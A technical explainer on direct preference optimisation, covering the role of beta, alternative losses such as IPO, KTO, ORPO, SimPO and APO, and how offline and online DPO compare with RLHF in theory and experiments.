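In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it converts a gap in log-ratios into a predicted preference. The two roles agree at the optimum, where a smaller $\beta$ means a larger change from the reference model for the same preference. For example, if 67% of judges prefer the chosen answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 0.7, which requires a log-ratio gap of 7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 70 when $\beta$ is 0.01.

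People often describe $\beta$ as the strength of a KL constraint, but the DPO loss contains no KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call the constraint implicit, since it acts only through the reference model's place in the formula. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, examined how this works by expanding the loss around the starting point. If $\rho$ is the log-ratio gap for a pair, then for small $\rho$

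$$-\log \sigma(\beta \rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The middle term pushes the two answers apart, and the squared term pulls the model back towards the reference. The gradient of a real KL penalty contains a similar squared term, but averages it over answers that the model currently writes, whereas DPO averages it over answers in the dataset. A model could therefore stay close to the reference on every answer in the dataset and still drift far from it on other text. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the squared term and the measured KL divergence moved together near the start of training, but were only loosely related once a small $\beta$ had let the model drift.

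$\beta$ also constrains the policy less when preferences are nearly unanimous. If judges always prefer one answer, the Bradley-Terry model can fit their preferences only with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples can produce apparent unanimity by chance. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, three judges will all pick it about half the time. With a single label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Early stopping limits the effect, and opposite labels on similar pairs should counteract each other in a network that generalises between them, but neither safeguard comes from $\beta$.

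$\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so reducing it makes the first updates smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters at several values of $\beta$, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The gradients at the first step were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. The final KL divergence per token rose from 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$ to 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, as the usual account predicts. But at the smallest value, $\beta = 0.0005$, the model hardly left its starting point because its updates were too small for the length of training.

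Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, hide much of this effect, but Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW when $\beta$ was very small. An actual run may therefore stop well short of the solution that the dataset and $\beta$ imply, though Lambert's description of DPO as going straight to that solution is a fair account of the minimum of the loss.

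Loss values from runs with different $\beta$ are not comparable either, since the loss depends only on $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap. Kruzhilov trained one model with $\beta = 0.01$ and another with $\beta = 0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their loss curves were nearly identical, so the loss could not have been used to choose between them. Yet one model had moved about three times as far from the reference model by KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

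No value of $\beta$ is best everywhere. Rafailov and colleagues did little tuning, using 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models and found that lowering $\beta$ generally improved results until it became too small. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used online DPO, the smallest value tested, 0.002, worked best. The model trained with it reached a peak quality rating of over 1,100 points on an Elo scale (the kind used to rank chess players), compared with under 400 for $\beta = 0.1$, and also moved much further from the reference model.

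Tang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results against a simulated judge at around $\beta = 1$. At 0.01 the model drifted far and got worse, and at 100 it barely moved. They trained for 20,000 steps at a learning rate at least ten times Rafailov and colleagues' default, which gave a model with a low $\beta$ plenty of opportunity to drift. They also found that neighbouring values of $\beta$ could give much the same drift and win rate if training stopped at a suitable step. A value of $\beta$ copied from another project is therefore hard to interpret without that project's learning rate and run length.

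### Running the training

In the textbook version, the developer collects pairs of answers from the reference model, as in RLHF. For their experiment on positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and made all six pairs from each set, 150,000 in total. They used a sentiment classifier to label the pairs. More often, developers use an existing dataset whose answers came from another model.

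Supervised fine-tuning normally comes first and provides the reference model, mainly because the derivation of DPO treats the answers in the preference pairs as samples from that model. If the answers look nothing like the model's usual output, their reference probabilities are tiny, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for such answers. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable fine-tuned model for their dialogue experiment, they trained a base model to imitate the chosen answers, then ran DPO. This brings the reference model closer to the data, although the answers still weren't sampled from it. Supervised fine-tuning also comes first because DPO only compares answers, and a model that cannot yet answer questions needs examples more than rankings.

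In each training step, the software computes the implicit rewards for a batch of pairs (64 in the original experiments), then the loss, and updates only the trained model's weights. The reference model never changes, so the developer can compute and store its log-probabilities once, before training, which frees the memory that a second model would occupy.

The learning rate must be chosen carefully. Rafailov and colleagues raised it gradually from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the method's delayed adoption to the time people needed to find suitable data and settings, especially "surprisingly low learning rates".

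The original code returns the implicit rewards of both answers along with the loss, so that developers can log them and plot the margin and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. The loss should be 0.693 before the first update. Any other value suggests a mistake, such as loading the wrong reference model or processing the text differently for the two models.

The chosen answers' log-probability is worth plotting separately, because it can fall even as the margin widens. This happens in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model shown in Lambert's lecture. The plot covers only answers in the dataset, so to measure the KL divergence, the developer has to pause training at intervals, have the model write new answers and score them under both that model and the reference model.

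## Other loss functions for preference data

DPO needs paired answers and a reference model. When the labels are unanimous, it keeps widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and its loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacement losses, most of which change one of these properties. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* sorts many of them by the baseline for the policy's probabilities, the shape of the loss curve, and any extra term that restrains the policy.

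### Near-certain and noisy labels

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, gives the gap a finite target. Let $\rho$ again be the log-ratio gap: the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the change in the rejected answer's. The IPO loss for a pair is

$$\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. The loss is zero there and rises on both sides, so if the gap exceeds 5, the next update reduces it.

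IPO's target comes from a change in the objective. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward in effect maximises the log-odds that people prefer the model's answers, and log-odds have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability itself, so going from 98% to 99% counts the same as going from 50% to 51%. Suppose many people label the same pair and $\beta$ is 0.1. If 80% of them favour one answer, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of 13.9 and the IPO loss at a gap of 3. If all of them favour it, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 5.

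Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When one answer had won all its comparisons, DPO drove the policy to that answer at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO kept the policy near the reference when $\beta$ was large.

A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target, IPO can reach zero loss while the pair is still in the wrong order. If the rejected answer starts 8 units of log-probability ahead and the target is 5, a perfect fit leaves it 3 units ahead. Starting gaps of that size are not unusual, because total log-probability depends heavily on length. A smaller $\beta$ would fix those pairs, but it would also let the model move further on all the others.

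Label smoothing is a simpler remedy for noisy votes. It keeps the DPO loss but assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability $\varepsilon$. If $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best margin is about 2.2, so even unanimous labels no longer push the margin up indefinitely. The drawback is that $\varepsilon$ is normally the same for every pair, so the loss treats a careful expert's label as no more reliable than a hurried annotator's.

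### Single ratings

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a loss function for ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value monetary gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains, about 2.25 times as much for the median person.

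The KTO loss for one rated answer is

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\hat r_\theta - \beta z_0)\big] & \text{if the answer is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta)\big] & \text{if the answer is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from DPO, $z_0$ is the reference point, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for desirable and undesirable answers. The logistic curve replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original function, which is numerically unstable in training.

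KTO compares each answer with $z_0$, the KL divergence from the reference model, where DPO uses the rejected answer. The aim in KTO is therefore for a good answer's log-probability to rise, relative to the reference model, by more than the average for the model's own answers, and for a bad answer's to rise by less.

Sampling new answers to measure the divergence at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from answers already in a small batch. They pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched answers, and replace a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased but quick to compute, and it requires at least two examples in the batch.

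Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether an opened item can be returned, gets three paragraphs of terms and conditions, and clicks thumbs-down. The reference model gives that answer a log-probability of −60. The table shows the loss for some possible states of the model, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_U = 1$. The last column gives the weight that scales the push on the answer's log-probability.

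| State of the model | Log-probability | $z_0$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Answer unchanged, model has drifted | −60 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Answer less probable | −70 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Answer far less probable | −100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Answer far more probable | −15 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the answer is exactly as probable as before, but the loss has dropped because the model's typical answers have become more probable. By the fourth row, the thumbs-down hardly affects the weights any more.

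KTO differs most from DPO in the last row. The model has become much more likely to write the answer that the customer disliked, and the loss is close to its maximum, but the update is tiny. DPO would give a badly misordered pair a weight near 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's small update an advantage, because an example that training cannot fit is often mislabelled. But they acknowledge that KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, and they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data in that case.

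They also say the reference point discourages blunt changes, because if the model raises a good answer's probability in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and cancels the gain. This effect is only indirect. For stability, the software treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so $z_0$ only changes how much each example counts, and no update directly reduces the divergence. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that this could in principle stop training from converging. Still, removing $z_0$ in one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4 points, so it does seem to help.

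The two weights let the developer treat good and bad ratings differently, which matters most when one kind is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight of the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If the shop has collected 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down ratings and leaves $\lambda_D$ at 1, then $\lambda_U$ should be between 6 and 9. The customer's complaint would start with a loss of 3 to 4.5 instead of 0.5, and its effect on the training update would grow in proportion. Despite the method's name, the recommended range makes the loss slightly more sensitive to gains than to losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that greater sensitivity to losses may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

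*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tested unbalanced data by discarding 90% of the good answers and setting $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full pairs. Another test kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers beat the dataset's own target answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, with margins of error of nearly 4 points. The ratings in these experiments came from splitting up preference pairs. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisier, so the results are stronger evidence that KTO can learn from ratings of single answers than that it can cope with the noise in them.

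### Losses without a reference model

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs neither a reference model nor a separate supervised stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began from the observation that supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers also makes the rejected ones more probable, since both are in the same general style. They therefore added a penalty to the supervised loss:

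$$-\log \bar p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)}{1-\bar p(y_w)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y_l)}{1-\bar p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\bar p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers do not automatically get lower values. The fractions are odds, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the chosen answer in the previous section's pair has 50 tokens and the rejected one 40, their log-probabilities of −40 and −38 give average token probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.39. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value that Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models, the supervised term pushes up the chosen answer's probability roughly 13 times as strongly as the preference term does. ORPO therefore mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, with a small correction from the preference term, so those answers need to be worth imitating. The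 OLMo 3 team's pairs would suit it poorly because imitating their chosen answers made the model worse.

Hong and colleagues' own comparison of ORPO with DPO is weak evidence. Their DPO version of Llama 2 produced output that they could not evaluate, which suggests that the training run failed and was not a fair baseline. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) later found that ORPO gave better results when it started from a supervised model than from a base model, so skipping the supervised stage worsens the results.

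Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), Meng and colleagues' own proposal, drops the reference model but keeps a DPO-like loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The reward is now the average log-probability per token ($|y|$ is the number of tokens), and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. Here $\beta$ only scales the reward, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 cannot be compared with DPO's. In the example pair, the averages are −0.80 and −0.95, so with $\beta = 2$ the chosen answer is ahead by 0.3. With $\gamma = 1$, that is 0.7 short of the margin, and the loss is 1.10. Unlike IPO's loss, which rises once the gap passes its target, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond the margin.

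Meng and colleagues chose this reward because it is close to what determines the text a model writes. DPO's reward measures change relative to the reference model, and in their DPO runs the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Without length normalisation, SimPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the score to 16.8. As $\gamma$ increased, the model ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but its answers eventually got worse.

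SimPO has no term that holds the model near its starting point, so it relies on a small learning rate and varied data. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization*, it can never safely be trained to convergence. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as hard to set and replaces them with a single threshold taken from the distribution of reward gaps before training. α-DPO, described in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), blends the SimPO and DPO objectives.

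Dropping the reference model also brings only modest savings in time and memory. SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation, but DPO can achieve the same memory saving if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance.

### Controlling the chosen answer's probability

The most direct way to keep the chosen answer from falling is to add a supervised term to the DPO loss:

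$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the previous section's example, two states had the same DPO loss of 0.403, but the chosen answer's log-probability was −38 in the first and −45 in the second. If that answer has 50 tokens and $\alpha$ is 1, the new total losses are 1.16 and 1.30, so training now favours the first state.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the term on mathematics problems. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO. With the extra term, it rose and the model solved more problems. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that adding the term beat plain DPO in its setting. However, a fall in the chosen answer's probability is not always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a model trained with a modified DPO loss improved while both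 the chosen and rejected answers became less probable.

Sometimes the chosen answer ought to fall. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct. If a model already writes answers worth 9 out of 10, a pair containing an 8 and a 6 has the right order, but raising the 8 would be a step backwards. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two versions. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, they are

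$$\text{APO-zero:}\;\; -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l) \qquad\qquad \text{APO-down:}\;\; \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Apart from a constant, it is KTO applied to both answers in a pair with the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more. At the first training step, its two terms cancel for the chosen answer, whose probability starts to fall only once a gap has opened between the two answers. The developer has to know which loss suits the data, and a mixed dataset may contain some pairs suited to each.

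### Comparing the losses

| Loss | Input | Reference model | Length normalisation | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | No | Unlimited gap on unanimous labels; chosen answer may fall |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | No | Can leave a pair misordered at zero loss |
| KTO | Single ratings | Yes | No | Can ignore hard but correct examples |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Yes | Imitates chosen answers even if they are poor |
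| SimPO | Pairs | No | Yes | Nothing holds the model near its start; two sensitive settings |
| APO | Pairs | Yes | No | Requires knowing how good the chosen answers are |
| DPO with supervised term | Pairs | Yes | In the added term | Imitates chosen answers even if they are poor |

Most comparisons between these losses come from people who were proposing a new one, and the new one usually wins. Meng and colleagues at least tuned the learning rate and the main settings separately for each method. Their results from 2024, as win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, were:

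| Training | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO still beat DPO after this tuning, and IPO, KTO and ORPO never did. But the search ranges allowed 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and only 12 for DPO. The highest learning rate tried was one millionth, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

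Their comparison has the opposite bias, since it ran every method at DPO's default learning rate. In that comparison, KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K and DPO scored 40.0. In Meng and colleagues' tests, KTO again scored much higher than DPO in mathematics on the Mistral base model (38.5 against 21.8), but slightly lower on the instruct model (38.8 against 40.3).

Newer work has not settled the ranking. *Explicit Preference Optimization* and *ξ-DPO* each report the best results for their own losses. Kruzhilov's two DPO runs differed only in $\beta$ and the learning rate, but their scores were about 14 points apart, more than twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the table. The models and scoring differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a gap of a few points between two losses could easily come from their settings.

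The form of the data is a more reliable basis for choosing a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that naturally comes as good or bad ratings, especially if one kind is scarce, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with few errors and contradictions. Changing the loss won't necessarily stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour from the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same pairs with six other losses (KTO, both forms of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), and each made it at least as sycophantic as DPO did.

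## How direct methods differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Under ideal conditions, DPO produces the same model as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Real training violates several of those conditions at once, and which method performs worse depends on which conditions fail.

### When both methods reach the same model

Suppose that both methods start from the same reference model and use the same $\beta$. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that they then reach the same best policy if four conditions hold:

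- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward.
- The pairs cover every answer that the reference model could write, and there are so many of them that chance plays no part.
- The reward model can express the true reward, and the language model can express the best policy for it.
- Both training runs find the exact optimum of their objectives.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods can agree without unlimited data. They agree on any set of preference pairs, however small, if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the language model can express implicitly, and the language model can represent the optimum. Training a separate reward model then gains nothing, because all the human information is in the pairs, and a reward model fitted to them can lose some of it but can't add any.

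Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for the further condition that the reference model must not favour the rejected answers too strongly. In the earlier example, where 67% of judges prefer the chosen answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy shifts the difference in log-probability by 7 units towards that answer. If the reference model puts the rejected answer 10 units ahead, the best policy still has it 3 units ahead. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases.

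That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The DPO loss for this pair is also lowest at a shift of 7 units, so DPO also leaves the rejected answer 3 units ahead. This is why Shi and colleagues' proof needs no such condition. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO gets stuck on badly ranked pairs because the gradients are weak, but every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however the reference model ranks it. Their calculation still shows that a model can be optimal for both methods and yet be more likely to write the answer that people like less.

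If people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods fit the same wrong formula, so this failure alone gives neither an advantage. The other three failures distinguish the methods more clearly.

### Answers that the pairs do not cover

Any real preference dataset contains only a tiny share of the answers a model could write, and DPO can shift probability to answers outside it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible answers. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as B has probability zero, wherever that probability goes, so a model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data perfectly. RLHF cannot produce this model, because the KL penalty is infinite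 for an answer the reference model never writes.

Real language models give every answer some probability, which makes the contrast less sharp. Suppose the reference model writes C once in a thousand times and $\beta$ is 0.1. RLHF would then make C nine times as probable as A only if the reward model scored C 0.84 higher than A. Nobody compared C with anything, so its score depends on how the reward model generalises, and an error of that size is possible.

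RLHF limits how much errors in the reward model can raise an answer's probability. If all the reward model's scores for a prompt lie within a range $R$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective can make no answer more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. With a range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so gibberish with a reference probability of $10^{-29}$ would still have a negligible probability. The DPO loss sets no such limit for answers outside the preference data.

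Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some missing answers too, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low under PPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that DPO and IPO can fail unless the pairs cover even answers far from the reference model's usual output, while RLHF has some protection because it measures the KL divergence on the model's own new answers.

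Poor coverage probably explains only part of the practical difference between DPO and online methods. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a true KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

### What each network can learn

Shi and colleagues also analysed training with unlimited data when the language model, the reward model or both are too limited. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy that model can represent, because it has the right reward and scores the model's own answers with it. DPO may end up with a worse policy, as in Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, and sampling new answers during training does not always help. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does better because it does not use one. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

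They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the language model's layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they instead weakened RLHF's reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. The experiment is small and its reward artificial, so it is weak evidence about which limitation matters more in a large assistant.

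Reward models are often much smaller than the language models they train. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a language model of 175 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that, despite its size advantage, the language model in DPO has a harder task than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas the language model has to turn the same preference into probabilities for individual tokens. It must learn at every step which next token tends to lead to a good answer, and that depends on how the reference model tends to continue the text as well as on what people prefer.

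DPO can need more data than a reward model because its learning problem is harder. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $(k \log d)/n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 92, so DPO would need around a hundred times as many pairs, ignoring constants. The reward model gets this advantage from a fitting method designed to pick out a few important features, and ordinary training may not achieve it.

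Still, more realistic tests gave similar results. Shi and colleagues trained copies of one model on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, some as reward models and some with DPO. The reward models ranked answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when there were few comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also found this on held-out summaries from the same source as the training data, so the implicit reward can be less accurate even on text like that it was trained on. The implicit reward was also worse at picking the best of several newly sampled summaries.

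### Fresh samples and online DPO

PPO trains on-policy, on answers that the current model writes, while standard DPO trains off-policy, on a fixed file of answer pairs. Even if the starting model wrote every answer in the file, the answers become less like the model's current output as training changes it. If the model develops a new fault during training, no pair in the file penalises it.

Online DPO combines the two approaches. At each step, the current model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model or another judge scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair for training with the ordinary DPO loss. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, training on a whole batch of pairs before sampling again. Semi-online DPO is in between, and every few steps it copies the latest weights to the model that generates the answers. All three are more complex than ordinary DPO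 because they need a judge and time to generate text.

The result can be very close to reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO, also samples a group of answers per prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and raises the probability of answers that are left with a positive number. Take a group of two, one correct with a reward of 1 and one wrong with a reward of 0. Subtracting the average leaves 0.5 and −0.5, so GRPO moves the weights in the direction

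$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

While the model still equals its reference, DPO's weight is also 0.5, and its update is the same apart from a factor of $\beta$. The methods diverge later because DPO's weight shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. GRPO also uses the size of the rewards, whereas DPO uses only their order.

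Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much fresh samples matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on real users' prompts, where a reward model scored the responses. The last two columns of the table show scores on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

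| Training | Answers come from | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | starting model | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | current model | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | current model | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. On mathematics, updating the model that wrote the answers only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step (58.9 on Math500), but in the chat experiments that interval made training unstable. Using answers from a recently updated model therefore mattered much more than the choice between the DPO loss and a reinforcement learning loss, at least for this one model.

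The benefit of fresh answers is puzzling in theory when a reward model trained on the original pairs labels them, because those labels add no new human judgements. To isolate the effect, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, loss and settings for the offline and online runs. The reward model learned from the same pairs as offline DPO. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. GPT-4o rated the online models' summaries higher, and a round of online DPO improved even a model that had already finished offline DPO.

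They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so the improvement probably didn't come from extra samples making the optimisation easier. Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when a single model had written all the answers, so the improvement didn't depend on reward models benefiting more than language models from pairs written by many different models.

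Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple scoring rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that would not score well under any simple rule. In support of this explanation, they found that reward models much smaller than the language model identified good summaries nearly as well as larger ones did. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument about data, but the experiments cover only summarisation, and there might be no gap between the methods on a task where good answers are as hard to recognise as to write.

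Training on fresh samples may also reduce likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answers' probability that often occurs during offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in their online mathematics runs, and adding a supervised term to prevent it did not help.

### What a separate reward model is good for

RLHF produces a separate reward model, which the developer can test before using it to train a language model. Movva and colleagues tested a reward model trained on LMArena votes and found that it scored unsafe answers above refusals. The developer can also use a reward model to score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled and to help train several language models. DPO's implicit reward can also score answers, but computing it requires both the trained model and the reference model, and changing which answers it scores highly requires training the language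 model again.

A better reward model does not always lead to a much better language model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 61.0 and 73.6 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one in PPO raised the language model's score on GSM8K from 53 to 58, but raised its average over 11 benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8.

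Separate rewards are also easy to combine. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts with a reward model, the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training only on mathematics problems whose answers were checked raised it to 58.7 but did little for chat, where the AlpacaEval 2 score was 36.2. Using both rewards in the same run gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. With offline DPO, a developer can mix pairs from different sources but has to fix the labels before training starts.

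The drawback is that training reinforces responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Answers in the chat runs grew longer and longer, which the team attributed to the reward model's bias towards length. Adding a reward can also do harm, as when OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it later withdrew.

### Head-to-head experiments

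The original comparison, from 2023, favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26%.

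The dialogue experiment in the DPO paper, which used HH-RLHF and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, did not include a proper PPO run. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to do better than the base model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and had a reward model pick the best. DPO did at least as well as this substitute.

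There is also some reason to doubt that PPO was well tuned in these experiments. In the experiment on film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods aim for the same trade-off between reward and divergence, and a well-tuned PPO run with the true reward should get close to the best possible trade-off.

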